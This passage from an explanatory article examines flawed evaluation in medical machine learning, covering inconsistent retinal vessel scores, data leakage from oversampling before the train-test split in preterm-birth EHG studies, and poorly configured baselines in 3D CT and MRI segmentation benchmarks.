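The package also has ready-made checks for ten public medical datasets, seven of them retinal. For DRIVE, it tests both regions and both kinds of averaging at once. mlscorecheck's *Retina image processing* page shows the result for an accuracy of 0.9494, a sensitivity of 0.7450 and a specificity of 0.9793 over the 20 test images. The program rules out scoring over all pixels under both kinds of averaging, but finds no conflict with scoring over the disc. The rearranged formula gives a vessel share of 12.8%, which also fits the disc. The page's comment below the output, that the scores fit no evaluation, contradicts this result and is wrong.

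Fazekas and Kovács used the general test on papers that classify photographs of skin lesions, for example as malignant or harmless. They took the ten most cited papers from a survey of the field and found seven suitable for testing. Two showed no inconsistency. Three had a few sets of inconsistent scores, probably because of typing errors. The remaining two had more serious problems.

One of these two papers reported accuracies higher than both the sensitivity and the specificity. This is impossible under the usual definitions, because accuracy is a weighted average of the two. Fazekas and Kovács tried several explanations, including that the authors had swapped accuracy and specificity, or had compared melanoma with only one of the two other types of lesion, but none fitted the stated test images.

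The other paper had used an uncommon definition. It calculated each score twice, once with each class as the "positive" one, and averaged the two results, weighted by class size. The weighted average of sensitivity is the same as accuracy. Suppose a test set has 100 malignant and 400 harmless lesions, and a program classifies 60 of the malignant and 360 of the harmless ones correctly. Its ordinary sensitivity is 0.60, but the weighted version is (100 × 0.60 + 400 × 0.90)/500 = 0.84. A reader who mistook this for ordinary sensitivity would believe that the program finds 84% of cancers, when it finds 60%.

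The weighted definition explains the second paper's numbers, so they are not calculation errors. However, they are useless as copied baselines for anyone who uses the ordinary definition of sensitivity. Fazekas and Kovács note that later papers often cite both papers' scores in their comparisons. The check covered only ten papers, chosen for their citations, so it does not show how common such problems are in the field, but it does show that heavily cited papers can have them.

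### Reporting since the 100-paper study

Some recent papers choose the scored region more carefully. *Artery-Vein Segmentation from Fundus Images using Deep Learning* (2025), which separates arteries from veins, notes that whole-image scores in earlier work are often high because of the many background pixels. It therefore also reports scores for pixels along the vessels' centre lines.

*MDFI-Net* clearly labels the region covered by each of its two rows of DRIVE scores, but the two rows are inconsistent. An error of 3.48% inside the disc amounts to about 2.4% of all pixels, so the accuracy over all pixels should be at most 0.976, but the paper reports 0.9791. Its disc scores also imply that vessels fill 9.0% of the disc, compared with about 13% in the standard test set. A different outline of the disc, extra black padding around the images or a printing error could each explain part of these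 discrepancies. Until someone identifies the cause, the paper's disc accuracy of 0.9652 is weak evidence that it improved on 0.9582.

Yan, Liu and colleagues made a larger comparison in *Evidence-Guided Selection of Retinal Vessel Segmentation Pipelines* (October 2026), running five programs on 244 images from six public datasets. They calculated every score inside the valid region of the image and did not use accuracy to choose between programs. Vessels filled only 8% to 15% of the visible field in these datasets, so a program that found no vessels would have an accuracy between 0.85 and 0.92.

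The comparison had to exclude DRIVE because one of the five programs, GAVE, was available as a network that its developers had already trained on DRIVE. Testing on DRIVE would have been unfair to the other four.

Yan and colleagues did not count how many recent papers state their scored region, so their study cannot show whether the practice has spread. They do report that results remain difficult to compare across studies because datasets, preprocessing, thresholds and evaluation protocols differ. For example, three of the five programs came from papers, published between 2024 and 2026, that did not state the threshold for calling a pixel a vessel. The scores for GAVE, one of these three, changed sharply with the threshold. Two of the five also had no reproducible training procedure.

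The benchmark gives little support to claims of superiority by small margins in this field. The table shows each program's F1 score, averaged over the six datasets, and its sensitivity to thin vessels.

| Program | Mean F1 | Sensitivity to thin vessels |
|---|---|---|
| FSG-Net | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| SA-UNetv2 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| DCP-1024 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| FR-UNet | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| GAVE | 0.73 | 0.51 |

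The best program varied from one dataset to another, and Yan and colleagues do not claim that the small gaps between the top programs are statistically significant. Average sensitivity varied more across the datasets of photographs (0.57 to 0.95) than across the programs (0.77 to 0.85).

Changing the training settings could also close most of the gap. FR-UNet's mean F1 rose from about 0.73 to 0.765 when Yan and colleagues lowered its dropout rate, the share of the network that training switches off at random. That would move it from last place to roughly level with second. The gain may be slightly overstated, because they compared the settings on the same images they used for the ranking. The ranking also compares complete programs rather than network designs, since three were retrained on one shared dataset and two came already trained on other data.

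Yan and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the scored region. Annotators often disagree about where a vessel ends, so the team recalculated the F1 scores without the pixels closest to the vessel edges. All five scores rose, but the order of the programs stayed the same. The choice of region distorted the rankings on DRIVE because different papers scored different regions, whereas Yan and colleagues scored every program on the same one.

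## Preterm birth: near-perfect scores from leaked data

In research on preterm birth, doing two steps in the wrong order raised AUCs from about 0.5 to more than 0.9, and eleven published studies appear to contain this error. By comparison, including the black border of a retinal photograph adds less than 0.02 to a program's accuracy.

A birth is preterm if it happens before 37 weeks of pregnancy. Researchers hope to predict it with electrohysterography (EHG), which records the electrical activity of the uterus through electrodes on the abdomen. PhysioNet's *Term-Preterm EHG Database* (2012) contains one 30-minute recording from each of 300 pregnancies at a hospital in Ljubljana, Slovenia, mostly from check-ups around week 22 or week 32. Only 38 of the pregnancies ended in preterm birth.

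With so few preterm cases, a classifier can do well in training by ignoring them. Fergus, Cheung and colleagues (2013), in *Prediction of Preterm Deliveries from EHG Signals Using Machine Learning*, saw this when they used the unmodified database. No AUC exceeded 0.61, and most of their classifiers identified no preterm cases. They then used oversampling.

### Oversampling before the split

Oversampling adds artificial cases of the rare class. The best-known method, SMOTE, takes a real preterm case a and a similar preterm case b, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them:

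new case = a + t × (b − a), where t is between 0 and 1

If t is small, the new case is almost a copy of a. This causes no leakage if researchers set the test cases aside first and blend only the training cases. Suppose instead that they oversample before setting the test cases aside, and that each recording has two measurements. Anna and Beth both delivered early, and their values are (2, 6) and (4, 8). Clara delivered at term, and her values are (2.5, 5.5).

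1. The program blends Anna with Beth, using t = 0.1. The artificial case has the values (2.2, 6.2) and the label "preterm".
2. The researchers split the data at random. Anna goes into the test set, while Beth, Clara and the artificial case go into the training set.
3. A simple classifier gives each test patient the label of the most similar training case. For Anna this is the artificial case, at a distance of 0.28, so the classifier correctly answers "preterm".

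If the researchers had split the data first, the program could not have used Anna's values. Her nearest neighbour among these cases would have been Clara, at a distance of 0.71, and the classifier would have predicted "term". The classifier succeeded in step 3 because of a near-copy of Anna, which would not help it classify a new patient.

Balancing the classes in the real database takes 224 artificial preterm cases. Each is generated from two real cases, so each real preterm case helps generate about twelve artificial ones. In ten-fold cross-validation, when a real preterm case is in the test set, ten or eleven of those twelve would typically be in the training data. Artificial cases would also make up 85% of all the preterm cases tested.

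In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) generated 10,000 random points with five values each and labelled a random tenth of them positive, so there was no pattern to learn. A classifier had an AUC of 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before splitting the data, 0.48 when they applied it afterwards, and 0.49 without it.

### Eleven studies rebuilt

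In January 2020, Vandewiele and colleagues searched the 160 papers that cited the database's original publication. They found 24 machine learning studies with clear results on the database, and suspected that eleven had oversampled the data before splitting it. They re-implemented all eleven, which meant programming more than fifty kinds of measurement, and tested each method both with oversampling before the split and with oversampling after it. The table lists the studies by first author.

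| Study | Published score | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fergus 2013 | AUC 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Ren 2015 | AUC 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Idowu 2015 | AUC 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Ahmed 2016 | AUC 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Fergus 2016 | AUC 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Jager 2018 | AUC 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Peng 2020 | AUC 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
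| Hussain 2015 | Accuracy 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Acharya 2017 | Accuracy 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Hoseinzadeh 2018 | Accuracy 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Khan 2019 | Accuracy 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

The last four studies reported accuracy, so their values in the final column are not directly comparable with the others. For the seven that reported AUC, the average fell from 0.96 to 0.55 after rebuilding.

This is stronger evidence than the failed rebuilds of the Camelyon systems, where poor copies could explain the low scores. Here the rebuilt methods came within 0.05 of every published score, but only when they included the error. Where a paper left out details, Vandewiele and colleagues made the most optimistic assumption, such as choosing the setting that gave the best performance. They could not show from the original code that each team had made the mistake, but they considered it very unlikely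 that they had missed near-perfect models because of small differences in their rebuilds.

Oversampling after the split raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.11 compared with no oversampling. Even with the best of 19 oversampling methods and tuned settings, no study's AUC exceeded 0.65.

Vandewiele and colleagues also tested how well single measurements separated the two groups. The best was sample entropy, a measure of the signal's irregularity, which had an AUC of 0.69 after two rounds of signal processing. The next best had AUCs of 0.68. These figures are probably too high, because the team picked the best of a few thousand measurements per signal using the same recordings that produced the scores. With 38 preterm cases, the best of a thousand independent, useless measurements would be expected to reach about 0.67 by chance. The real measurements overlap heavily, so the highest AUC expected by chance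 is somewhat lower, but 0.69 is still weak evidence of a useful signal.

### Arithmetic evidence against one paper

Fazekas and Kovács later applied their consistency test to the 2017 study by Acharya and colleagues. One set of its scores, from five-fold cross-validation, was an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733. (The accuracy of 0.97 in the table is the figure that Vandewiele and colleagues cite from the same study.)

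The formula for the share of positive cases, which revealed the scored region in retinal images, gives a quick estimate here:

preterm share = (0.9733 − 0.9447)/(0.9733 − 0.9139) ≈ 0.48

The real share of preterm cases is 38/300, or 0.13. Acharya and colleagues had mentioned oversampling the preterm cases to 244, which would raise their share to 244/(244 + 262), or 0.48.

The full test must also account for how the cases were divided among the five folds, because averaging over uneven folds can change the scores. Fazekas and Kovács tried all 918 ways to distribute 38 preterm and 262 term cases, and none could produce the three scores. With 244 preterm cases, they found a distribution that could. The reported scores therefore cannot come from proper cross-validation on the original 300 recordings, but test data that included artificial patients could have produced them.

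### The other thirteen studies

Eight of the remaining studies tested their models on a subset of the recordings without explaining why. A smaller test set makes the score less certain, and one with equal numbers of preterm and term births makes the task look easier than it is. For example, if a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.70 and half the women deliver early, 70% of the women it flags will deliver early. With the database's actual share of preterm births, only 25% will.

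Two more studies cut the recordings into segments and treated each segment as a separate case. Vandewiele and colleagues warn that segments of one recording must not appear in both the training and test sets, where they would have the same effect as Anna's near-copy.

They judged only three studies to have a sound evaluation, and these reported much lower scores or small gains:

- Ryu and Park added a new measurement and raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.60. They also used balanced subsets, but averaged over 100 random ones, which makes the result more stable.
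- Janjarasjitt used a single measurement and reported a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 0.71. Vandewiele and colleagues thought this might still be optimistic, and noted that the sample entropy values supplied with the database did about as well.
- Sadi-Ahmed and Kedir-Talha detected contractions in the 138 later recordings and reported an accuracy of 0.89.

An accuracy of 0.89 is less impressive than it looks next to AUCs of 0.60, because 119 of those 138 women delivered at term. A program that always answered "term" would have an accuracy of 0.86 without detecting a single preterm birth. The model classified only four more women correctly. A model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.80 would find four out of five preterm births, but its accuracy would be 0.80, lower than that of the program that always answered "term".

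The trivial score is 0.87 on the full database but 0.50 on a balanced version, so papers that report accuracy should also report the trivial score for their test data.

### Honest models against leaked baselines

Suppose a team tests a new model on clean data and gets an AUC of 0.70, higher than any of the eleven corrected AUCs. If the team copied its baselines from the original papers, its model would look worse than those baselines, with an AUC at least 0.19 below each of the seven published ones. Reviewers might reject the paper, or the team might abandon a method that was better than its rivals, while a team that also leaked its test data would not face this problem.

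The leaked scores were still cited after the critique. *Prediction of Preterm Delivery from Unbalanced EHG Database* (2022) describes oversampling as having "resolved" the database's imbalance. Its review of earlier work lists an AUC of 0.95 for Fergus and colleagues' best classifier and an accuracy of 0.927 for Hussain and colleagues. Both studies are among the eleven.

Replacing the leaked scores with corrected ones helps only if the new model's evaluation is also clean. Jayakody, Jayasooriya and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrotemporal Feature Extraction in EHG Signals and Tocograms*, cite Vandewiele and colleagues and print original and corrected AUCs side by side for six of the studies. The corrected values run from 0.52 to 0.64, and the new model's AUC is 0.9988. Its lead over the best of the six is 0.36, whereas the uncorrected scores would have left a lead of only 0.004. (The table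 also includes other studies, with AUCs of up to 0.97.)

This 0.9988 comes from a different, much smaller collection of 13 preterm and 13 term recordings. Jayakody and colleagues cut each recording into ten three-minute segments and split the data by segment, so parts of the same recording were in both the training and test data. They avoided the oversampling error but made the other error that Vandewiele and colleagues had warned about.

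They also tested their method on the 300-pregnancy database and got an AUC of 0.9705. In each round they used all 380 preterm segments and a random 380 of the 2,620 term segments. On average, a preterm test segment therefore had about seven segments from the same recording in the training data, while a term test segment had about one. Oversampling before the split creates a similar imbalance, because it also leaves the training data with more samples closely related to the preterm test cases than to the term ones.

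### Scores from 2025 and 2026

A follow-up by largely the same team suggests how much leakage between segments may have raised the earlier score. *Empirical mode decomposition and interpretable machine learning for preterm birth classification* (Tilakarathna, Jayakody et al., 2026) used the same 26 recordings but kept all segments of a recording on the same side of the split. With three-minute segments, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.997 for the same type of classifier in the 2025 paper. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, because the two papers used different measurements and the later one scored whole recordings instead of segments.

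Even 0.82 may be too high. The 26 recordings came from only 18 pregnancies, and the public files do not link recordings to pregnancies, so recordings from the same woman could still be on both sides of the split. Tilakarathna and colleagues also chose their signal component, classifier and settings on the same data. They call the result exploratory. With 13 recordings in each group, a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.65 to 0.98, even if the recordings were independent.

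Other recent papers report scores close to those of the eleven studies. *LaborEase* (Cheema, Mohy-Ud-Din and colleagues, 2025) combined the database with recordings from the team's own wearable device, used a variant of SMOTE, and reported test accuracies of 0.94 and 0.96. *Improved classification of term and preterm births from electrohysterogram signals* (2026) reports AUCs of up to 0.96 on 300 pregnancies. Neither abstract explains how the study separated training and test data. The scores could be sound, but Vandewiele and colleagues could reach this level only with leakage, so readers should look for a clear account of the split before using either paper as a baseline.

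The least favourable recent result comes from Adetunji and Oyewusi (2026), in *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction*. They kept each of the 300 recordings whole, fitted every preparation step on training data only, and found an AUC of 0.493, which is no better than guessing. The published 95% interval of 0.467 to 0.520 looks too narrow for 38 preterm cases, and roughly 0.40 to 0.59 would be more realistic. The analysis made ten predictions for each woman, and treating them as predictions for ten different women would give an interval about as narrow as the published one.

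The recordings may still be useful, since this result comes from a logistic regression on measurements supplied with the database or derived from them, and a network that reads the raw signal might find more. Adetunji and Oyewusi cite a 2023 deep learning study that also kept recordings whole and had AUCs of about 0.74 to 0.78. The review *Electrohysterography for Uterine Contractility Monitoring* (2026) reports some predictive information in the signal but describes the evidence as largely retrospective.

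Adetunji and Oyewusi also let the model abstain when it was uncertain, which it did for 72.7% of predictions. It was right in 62.4% of the remaining predictions, which the paper's table describes as 4.9 times the prevalence of preterm birth. Prevalence is the accuracy of a program that always answers "preterm", whereas a program that always answered "term" would be right for 87% of the women in the database.

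## Segmenting 3D scans: new networks against a well-configured older one

In the preterm birth studies, new models looked good because leakage raised their scores. A new model can also look good because its baseline scored too low. This problem is well studied in the segmentation of CT and MRI scans, where a network labels every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as background or as part of an organ or tumour.

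The usual baseline is the U-Net, a convolutional network from 2015. Its layers pass small filters over the scan, combining each voxel with its neighbours. The first half, the encoder, repeatedly shrinks the scan, which helps the network recognise large structures but loses their exact position. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the result back to full size. Skip connections carry the encoder's detailed early versions of the scan to the decoder, which uses them to draw precise edges.

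### What nnU-Net sets automatically

The U-Net's design leaves many settings open. Isensee, Petersen and colleagues (2018), in *nnU-Net*, argued that researchers often choose them badly when they use the U-Net as a baseline. Almost any addition can improve a poorly configured network, because it has so much room for improvement. In the team's preliminary experiments, recently published additions did not help networks that were already fully optimised. The team therefore kept the U-Net almost unchanged and wrote a program, nnU-Net ("no-new-Net"), that measures a dataset and derives the settings from fixed rules:

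- Resolution: scanners produce voxels of different sizes, so the program converts every scan to the dataset's median voxel size.
- Patch size: a whole scan rarely fits into a graphics card's memory, so the network trains on blocks called patches. These start at 128 × 128 × 128 voxels, and the program adjusts their proportions to the typical scan.
- Batch size: the network processes two large patches before each adjustment of its numbers, or more if the scans are small.
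- Depth: the encoder halves each dimension, up to five times, until about eight voxels remain.
- Training schedule: the learning rate drops to a fifth when progress stalls for 30 epochs (rounds of 250 batches), and training ends when a longer stall follows. Later versions train for 1,000 epochs.

A typical liver scan in the 2018 study measured 482 × 512 × 512 voxels, so a standard patch covered less than 2% of it. Scans of the hippocampus, a small part of the brain, measured 36 × 50 × 35, and the program gave them patches of 40 × 56 × 40 and a batch size of nine. With the liver settings, about 97% of each hippocampus patch would have been empty padding.

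Resolution alone can have a large effect on a network's Dice score. On lung tumours, a 3D U-Net scored 55.87 at full resolution and 65.33 on coarser copies of the scans, probably because each patch then covered more of the lung. (Studies in this field usually print Dice scores as percentages, so 55.87 means 0.5587.) On liver tumours, the coarser copies lowered the score from 61.74 to 47.01. nnU-Net handles this by training several versions of the network and choosing between them by cross-validation. When its developers submitted their paper, nnU-Net led the Medical Segmentation Decathlon's leaderboard on all but one of the 13 structures in the first seven tasks.

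### Four pitfalls

Many developers have since tried to beat the U-Net with designs from other fields. A Transformer, the design behind most language models, compares parts of its input with one another. A Mamba network processes its input as a long sequence and keeps a running summary, which takes less computation on large scans than a Transformer's comparisons. Both can relate distant parts of a scan, which small filters do poorly.

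In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) examined the claims for these networks and described four common pitfalls. One is combining a new idea with other improvements that the baseline lacks, such as extra training data, pretraining or more computing power. Some leaderboard entries, for example, average the predictions of 20 networks, while rival entries do not.

Authors also configure baselines poorly. Isensee and colleagues list seven studies that claimed superiority without testing against nnU-Net or any similar automatically configured baseline. The team doubts that spending equal time tuning the baseline and the new network solves this, because most published networks come without instructions for adapting them to a new dataset.

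Another pitfall is testing on too few datasets, or on unsuitable ones. Recent studies that claimed superiority used a median of three datasets. Finally, reporting is inconsistent. Leaderboards let teams process their predictions in different ways, and authors who avoid leaderboards often choose their own small test sets or report results for only some organs.

*Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), which compares large pretrained models with specialised ones, draws a similar lesson from nnU-Net, calling the configuration of a baseline "a methodological question rather than an implementation detail".

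### The 2024 benchmark

Isensee and colleagues then tested 19 configurations on six datasets, using five-fold cross-validation with the same splits for every network. They trained each network on one graphics card with 40 GB of memory, and all but one from scratch. The table shows some of the Dice scores. The kidney score is an average over several regions, including the kidneys, tumours and cysts.

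| Network | Type | Kidney tumours (KiTS) | Abdominal organs (AMOS) | Heart (ACDC) | Training time in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original nnU-Net | Convolutional | 86.04 | 88.64 | 91.54 | 9 |
| nnU-Net ResEnc M | Convolutional | 86.79 | 88.77 | 91.99 | 12 |
| nnU-Net ResEnc XL | Convolutional | 88.67 | 89.68 | 91.48 | 66 |
| MedNeXt L (k3) | Convolutional | 88.25 | 89.62 | 92.65 | 68 |
| CoTr | Transformer hybrid | 84.59 | 88.02 | 90.56 | 18 |
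| SwinUNETR | Transformer hybrid | 81.27 | 83.81 | 91.29 | 15 |
| nnFormer | Transformer hybrid | 75.85 | 81.55 | 92.40 | 8 |

On kidney tumours, the original nnU-Net beat SwinUNETR by almost five points and nnFormer by ten. Isensee and colleagues conclude that the Transformer networks fail to match it. All four they tested scored lower than it on five datasets, but on the heart scans nnFormer and a newer version of SwinUNETR scored higher.

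The ResEnc versions of nnU-Net show how much computing power can contribute. ResEnc M used slightly more time and memory than the original and scored 0.75 points higher on kidney tumours. ResEnc XL gained another 1.88 points, but it took 66 hours instead of 12 and four times the memory. A developer who compared a network of that size with the original nnU-Net could therefore report a gain of more than two points without a new idea. nnU-Net's rules exist partly because memory is limited. *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) explains that, with unlimited memory, training on patches that cover the entire scan would generally be better.

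Auto3DSeg, a rival framework that had won the 2023 kidney tumour competition, scored 83.73 on one of the five kidney splits with its best network and standard settings. Isensee and colleagues then followed an official tutorial and gave the network larger patches, longer training and eight graphics cards, which raised the score to 87.77. On scores alone, this clearly beat the original nnU-Net's 86.25, but it took 28 times as much computing time. ResEnc M scored 87.91 in less than a twentieth of Auto3DSeg's time.

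### U-Mamba without Mamba

In *U-Mamba*, Ma, Li and Wang (2024) claimed that their network outperformed the leading convolutional and Transformer networks on all their tasks. On abdominal CT scans, its best Dice score was 86.83, against 86.15 for nnU-Net. On MRI scans, its best was 85.01, against 83.09 for nnU-Net. Each test set had only 50 scans, so the smaller margin, on CT, could easily be due to chance.

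Ma and colleagues made the comparison careful in many respects, running every network inside nnU-Net's framework with the same preprocessing and number of epochs. They described the architecture as "the only differing factor", but theirs differed from nnU-Net's in two ways. It added Mamba layers, and it replaced plain convolutions with residual blocks, which add their input to their output, making deep networks easier to train.

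Residual blocks were already a known improvement. nnU-Net's official code had included a residual version since 2019. *Extending nnU-Net is all you need* (2022) reported a Dice gain of about 1% from adding residual connections to the encoder and changing the resolution and patch size.

To find the source of U-Mamba's gain, Isensee and colleagues switched off the Mamba layers and kept everything else. The table compares this version with the original nnU-Net and with the U-Mamba variant that has Mamba layers only at the bottom of the "U".

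| Dataset | Original nnU-Net | U-Mamba without Mamba layers | U-Mamba with Mamba layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs (BTCV) | 83.08 | 83.69 | 83.51 |
| Heart (ACDC) | 91.54 | 91.89 | 91.79 |
| Liver and tumours (LiTS) | 80.09 | 80.57 | 80.40 |
| Brain tumours (BraTS) | 91.24 | 91.26 | 91.26 |
| Kidney tumours (KiTS) | 86.04 | 85.98 | 86.22 |
| Abdominal organs (AMOS) | 88.64 | 89.04 | 89.13 |

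U-Mamba did beat the original nnU-Net on all six datasets, but its Mamba layers do not explain the average gain, which came from the rest of the network. Without those layers, the network was already 0.30 points ahead of nnU-Net on average, and adding them lowered the average by 0.02. The exception is kidney tumours, where the version without Mamba did not beat nnU-Net. It scored 85.98 and the version with Mamba scored 86.22, but scores varied by about two points between the five splits, so the 0.24 difference is weak evidence that the layers helped.

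A second variant, with Mamba layers throughout the encoder, averaged 0.48 points less than the version without them and took twice as long to train. Isensee and colleagues did not repeat the test on Ma and colleagues' test sets, where the MRI margin was 1.92 points, much larger than any margin in the table. Their conclusion that residual blocks produced the original gains is therefore a plausible inference from other data.

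In *Primus*, Wald, Roy and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of test to nine well-known Transformer networks, replacing the Transformer blocks with a step that passes its input on unchanged. Six of the nine networks lost less than 3% of their performance, and four improved. Most were hybrids with large convolutional parts. SwinUNETR, for example, has almost twice as many parameters outside its Transformer blocks as nnU-Net has in total.

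If a network does equally well without a component, the rest of the network can do that component's work, but the component may still have been active in the complete network. This limitation of the test matters little for a claim of superiority, which requires the component to improve the result. The three networks that clearly depended on their Transformer blocks were also among the weakest.

### Which datasets can separate methods

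Isensee and colleagues also asked which datasets are useful for such comparisons. They calculated how much the average scores of different methods vary, and how much one method's score varies across the five splits:

suitability = standard deviation between methods / standard deviation within one method

A high value means the differences between methods are large compared with the noise. The study's appendix also gives the values without Auto3DSeg's three entries, two of which had very low scores on several datasets.

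| Dataset | Scans | Suitability, all methods | Suitability without Auto3DSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV | 30 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| BraTS | 1,251 | 1.27 | 0.53 |
| LiTS | 131 | 1.32 | 0.63 |
| ACDC | 200 | 3.57 | 1.02 |
| KiTS | 489 | 4.35 | 1.63 |
| AMOS | 360 | 4.74 | 4.77 |

BTCV is a poor benchmark because it is so small. Each split tests only six patients, and a method's score typically varies by 2.4 points between splits. BraTS has plenty of patients and little noise, but the methods hardly differ on it, with all except Auto3DSeg's entries scoring between 90.2 and 91.5. Yet one of these two datasets made up at least half of the tests in several studies that Isensee and colleagues criticise.

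The measure depends heavily on which methods it includes. Isensee and colleagues recommend ACDC, KiTS and AMOS, but the value for ACDC falls to 1.02 when Auto3DSeg is excluded. Only AMOS keeps a high value with or without Auto3DSeg.

The measure also doesn't account for all methods being tested on the same patients. Suppose method A scores 80, 82, 84, 86 and 88 on five splits, and method B scores exactly one point more on each. The suitability is only 0.22, because scores vary far more between splits than between methods, but a paired comparison would easily detect B's advantage. A low value is a good reason to distrust a comparison of averages, but it does not prove that a dataset cannot be used to distinguish two methods.

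### Reasons for caution about the benchmark

The 2024 study declares no competing interests, but its first author also led the development of nnU-Net, and a result in nnU-Net's favour benefits its developers' reputation. MedNeXt, which had the highest score on every dataset except KiTS, comes from the same research centre, the DKFZ. So does its successor, which Roy, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MedNeXt-v2*. But the study also criticises the centre's own work, citing the original MedNeXt paper as an example of comparing a network with baselines that had less computing power.

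MedNeXt's lead also seems to come partly from resolution. On the heart scans, it scored 0.96 points higher than the mid-sized nnU-Net ResEnc L. When Isensee and colleagues gave ResEnc L voxels of equal length in all directions, as MedNeXt had, the gap shrank to 0.01. On BTCV, the same change removed about half of the gap. nnFormer led the original nnU-Net by 0.86 points on the heart scans, which is less than ResEnc L gained there from the change in resolution, so that lead is weak evidence for nnFormer's architecture.

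Most of the competing networks ran in nnU-Net's framework, which might have favoured nnU-Net, but the developers of nnFormer, CoTr and U-Mamba had built their networks in it. Isensee and colleagues moved only the two versions of SwinUNETR into it, and the original version scored higher there than in Auto3DSeg on five of the six datasets.

A more serious concern is that the rivals mostly ran on default or previously published settings, so some of them may have been weak baselines too. SwinUNETR's scores suggest that the settings matter. The 2024 study gives it 81.27 on kidney tumours, while Wald and colleagues, from the same laboratory and also using nnU-Net's framework, report 75.07. Their figure leaves out one of the five splits, but if both studies used the same splits, the missing one would have to score 106 out of 100 to explain the gap. The two studies must have configured or trained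 the network differently, and the six-point gap between them is larger than the margin by which SwinUNETR originally trailed nnU-Net.

The benchmark also excluded pretraining, in which a network first learns from other scans, except in Auto3DSeg's version of SwinUNETR, which loads pretrained weights by default. This tests architecture more directly, but the SwinUNETR paper presented pretraining as part of its method. In a separate experiment, Isensee and colleagues found that pretraining raised the score of STU-Net L, a large convolutional network, from 85.84 to 88.32 on kidney tumours. A gain of that size could change many positions in the ranking.

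One reviewer for the MICCAI conference raised this point and suspected that pretrained Transformers would do better. The published paper accordingly limits its conclusion to networks trained from scratch on datasets of limited size. A second reviewer objected that the study did not test blood vessel segmentation or diffusion-based networks, and that it proposed no original method. A third considered the pitfalls well known and recommended rejection even after reading the authors' reply. In that reply, Isensee and colleagues noted that MICCAI had once rejected the nnU-Net paper for a perceived lack of novelty.

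The developers of the criticised networks do not appear to have published a rebuttal, but some of them took part in a benchmark where they could configure their own networks.

### Touchstone

Bassi and colleagues organised that benchmark, Touchstone. The training set had 5,195 CT scans from 76 hospitals, more than ten times as many as KiTS. A team at Johns Hopkins University scored the results on 5,160 scans from its own hospital and 743 from TotalSegmentator, a Swiss collection. The table gives average Dice scores over nine abdominal structures.

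| Network | Framework | Johns Hopkins | TotalSegmentator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNeXt | nnU-Net | 89.2 | 80.9 |
| MedFormer | Its own | 89.0 | 80.0 |
| STU-Net-L | nnU-Net | 89.0 | 83.0 |
| U-Net | nnU-Net | 88.9 | 82.3 |
| ResEncL | nnU-Net | 88.8 | 82.7 |
| Swin UNETR | MONAI | 84.8 | 55.8 |
| UNETR | MONAI | 83.3 | 46.8 |

The plain U-Net scored within 0.3 points of the best network on the first test set and within 0.7 on the second. This strongly supports the 2024 study, because the inventors had good reason to configure their own networks well and the test scans came from outside the training set. The evidence is not fully independent, since Isensee and several colleagues are among Touchstone's many co-authors. However, researchers from NVIDIA, which develops MONAI, are also co-authors, and the Johns Hopkins team did the scoring.

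Touchstone also shows that a network with Transformer components can compete: MedFormer, which combines convolution and attention, tied for first with MedNeXt on the Johns Hopkins scans. Bassi and colleagues decline to conclude that convolutional networks are inherently better, because nnU-Net's superior configuration could explain these networks' success. The much lower scores of Swin UNETR and UNETR could be due to their training framework as well as their design.

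Better training data made more difference than the choice among the leading networks. Bassi and colleagues found errors in 32.4% of the aorta labels in the training set and reduced that share to 5.4%. They also made a smaller correction to the kidney labels. Retraining ResEncL on the corrected labels raised its average from 88.8 to 89.5 on the Johns Hopkins scans and from 82.7 to 84.5 on TotalSegmentator. Both new averages are higher than those of every network trained on the old labels.

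### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons disagree about Mamba, largely because they use different baselines. Torrejón, Hernández and Sánchez (2026), in *A Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Models for Multi-task 3D Brain Tumor Segmentation*, trained five networks on two collections of brain tumour scans under nearly identical settings. SegMambaV2 came first on both, with Dice scores of 72.5 and 75.6, compared with 67.4 and 71.4 for a 3D U-Net. They conclude that Mamba-type networks have a consistent advantage.

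But their U-Net had only 2.0 million parameters, compared with 138.8 million in SegMambaV2 and about 31 million in the standard nnU-Net, which they did not test. They also gave the two Mamba networks a lower learning rate to keep training stable. Training was also short. On the first collection, each network was trained on about 72,000 patches, assuming one patch per scan in each epoch, compared with 500,000 in nnU-Net's usual schedule. The experiment supports preferring SegMambaV2 to this small U-Net after brief training, but it does not show that Mamba layers caused the difference.

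Wald and colleagues found the opposite order when they trained SegMamba, the earlier version, for nnU-Net's full 1,000 epochs. It scored lower than the original nnU-Net on eight of nine datasets. In *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI*, four other architectures, including U-Mamba and SwinUNETR, detected 71.5% to 77.9% of small brain lesions, compared with 79.6% for nnU-Net. That study used the default settings for those four architectures, so it also doesn't show how well they would do with individual tuning.

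Comparing networks under identical settings can be unfair, because the settings may suit one network better than another. *LightMIS* (2026), which introduces a very small network, acknowledges this about its own comparison. Touchstone instead lets each inventor choose the settings, but then nobody can tell how much of a difference comes from the architecture. That approach suits a hospital that needs to know which complete system works best, but a paper that credits a new layer for an improvement needs to hold everything else constant.

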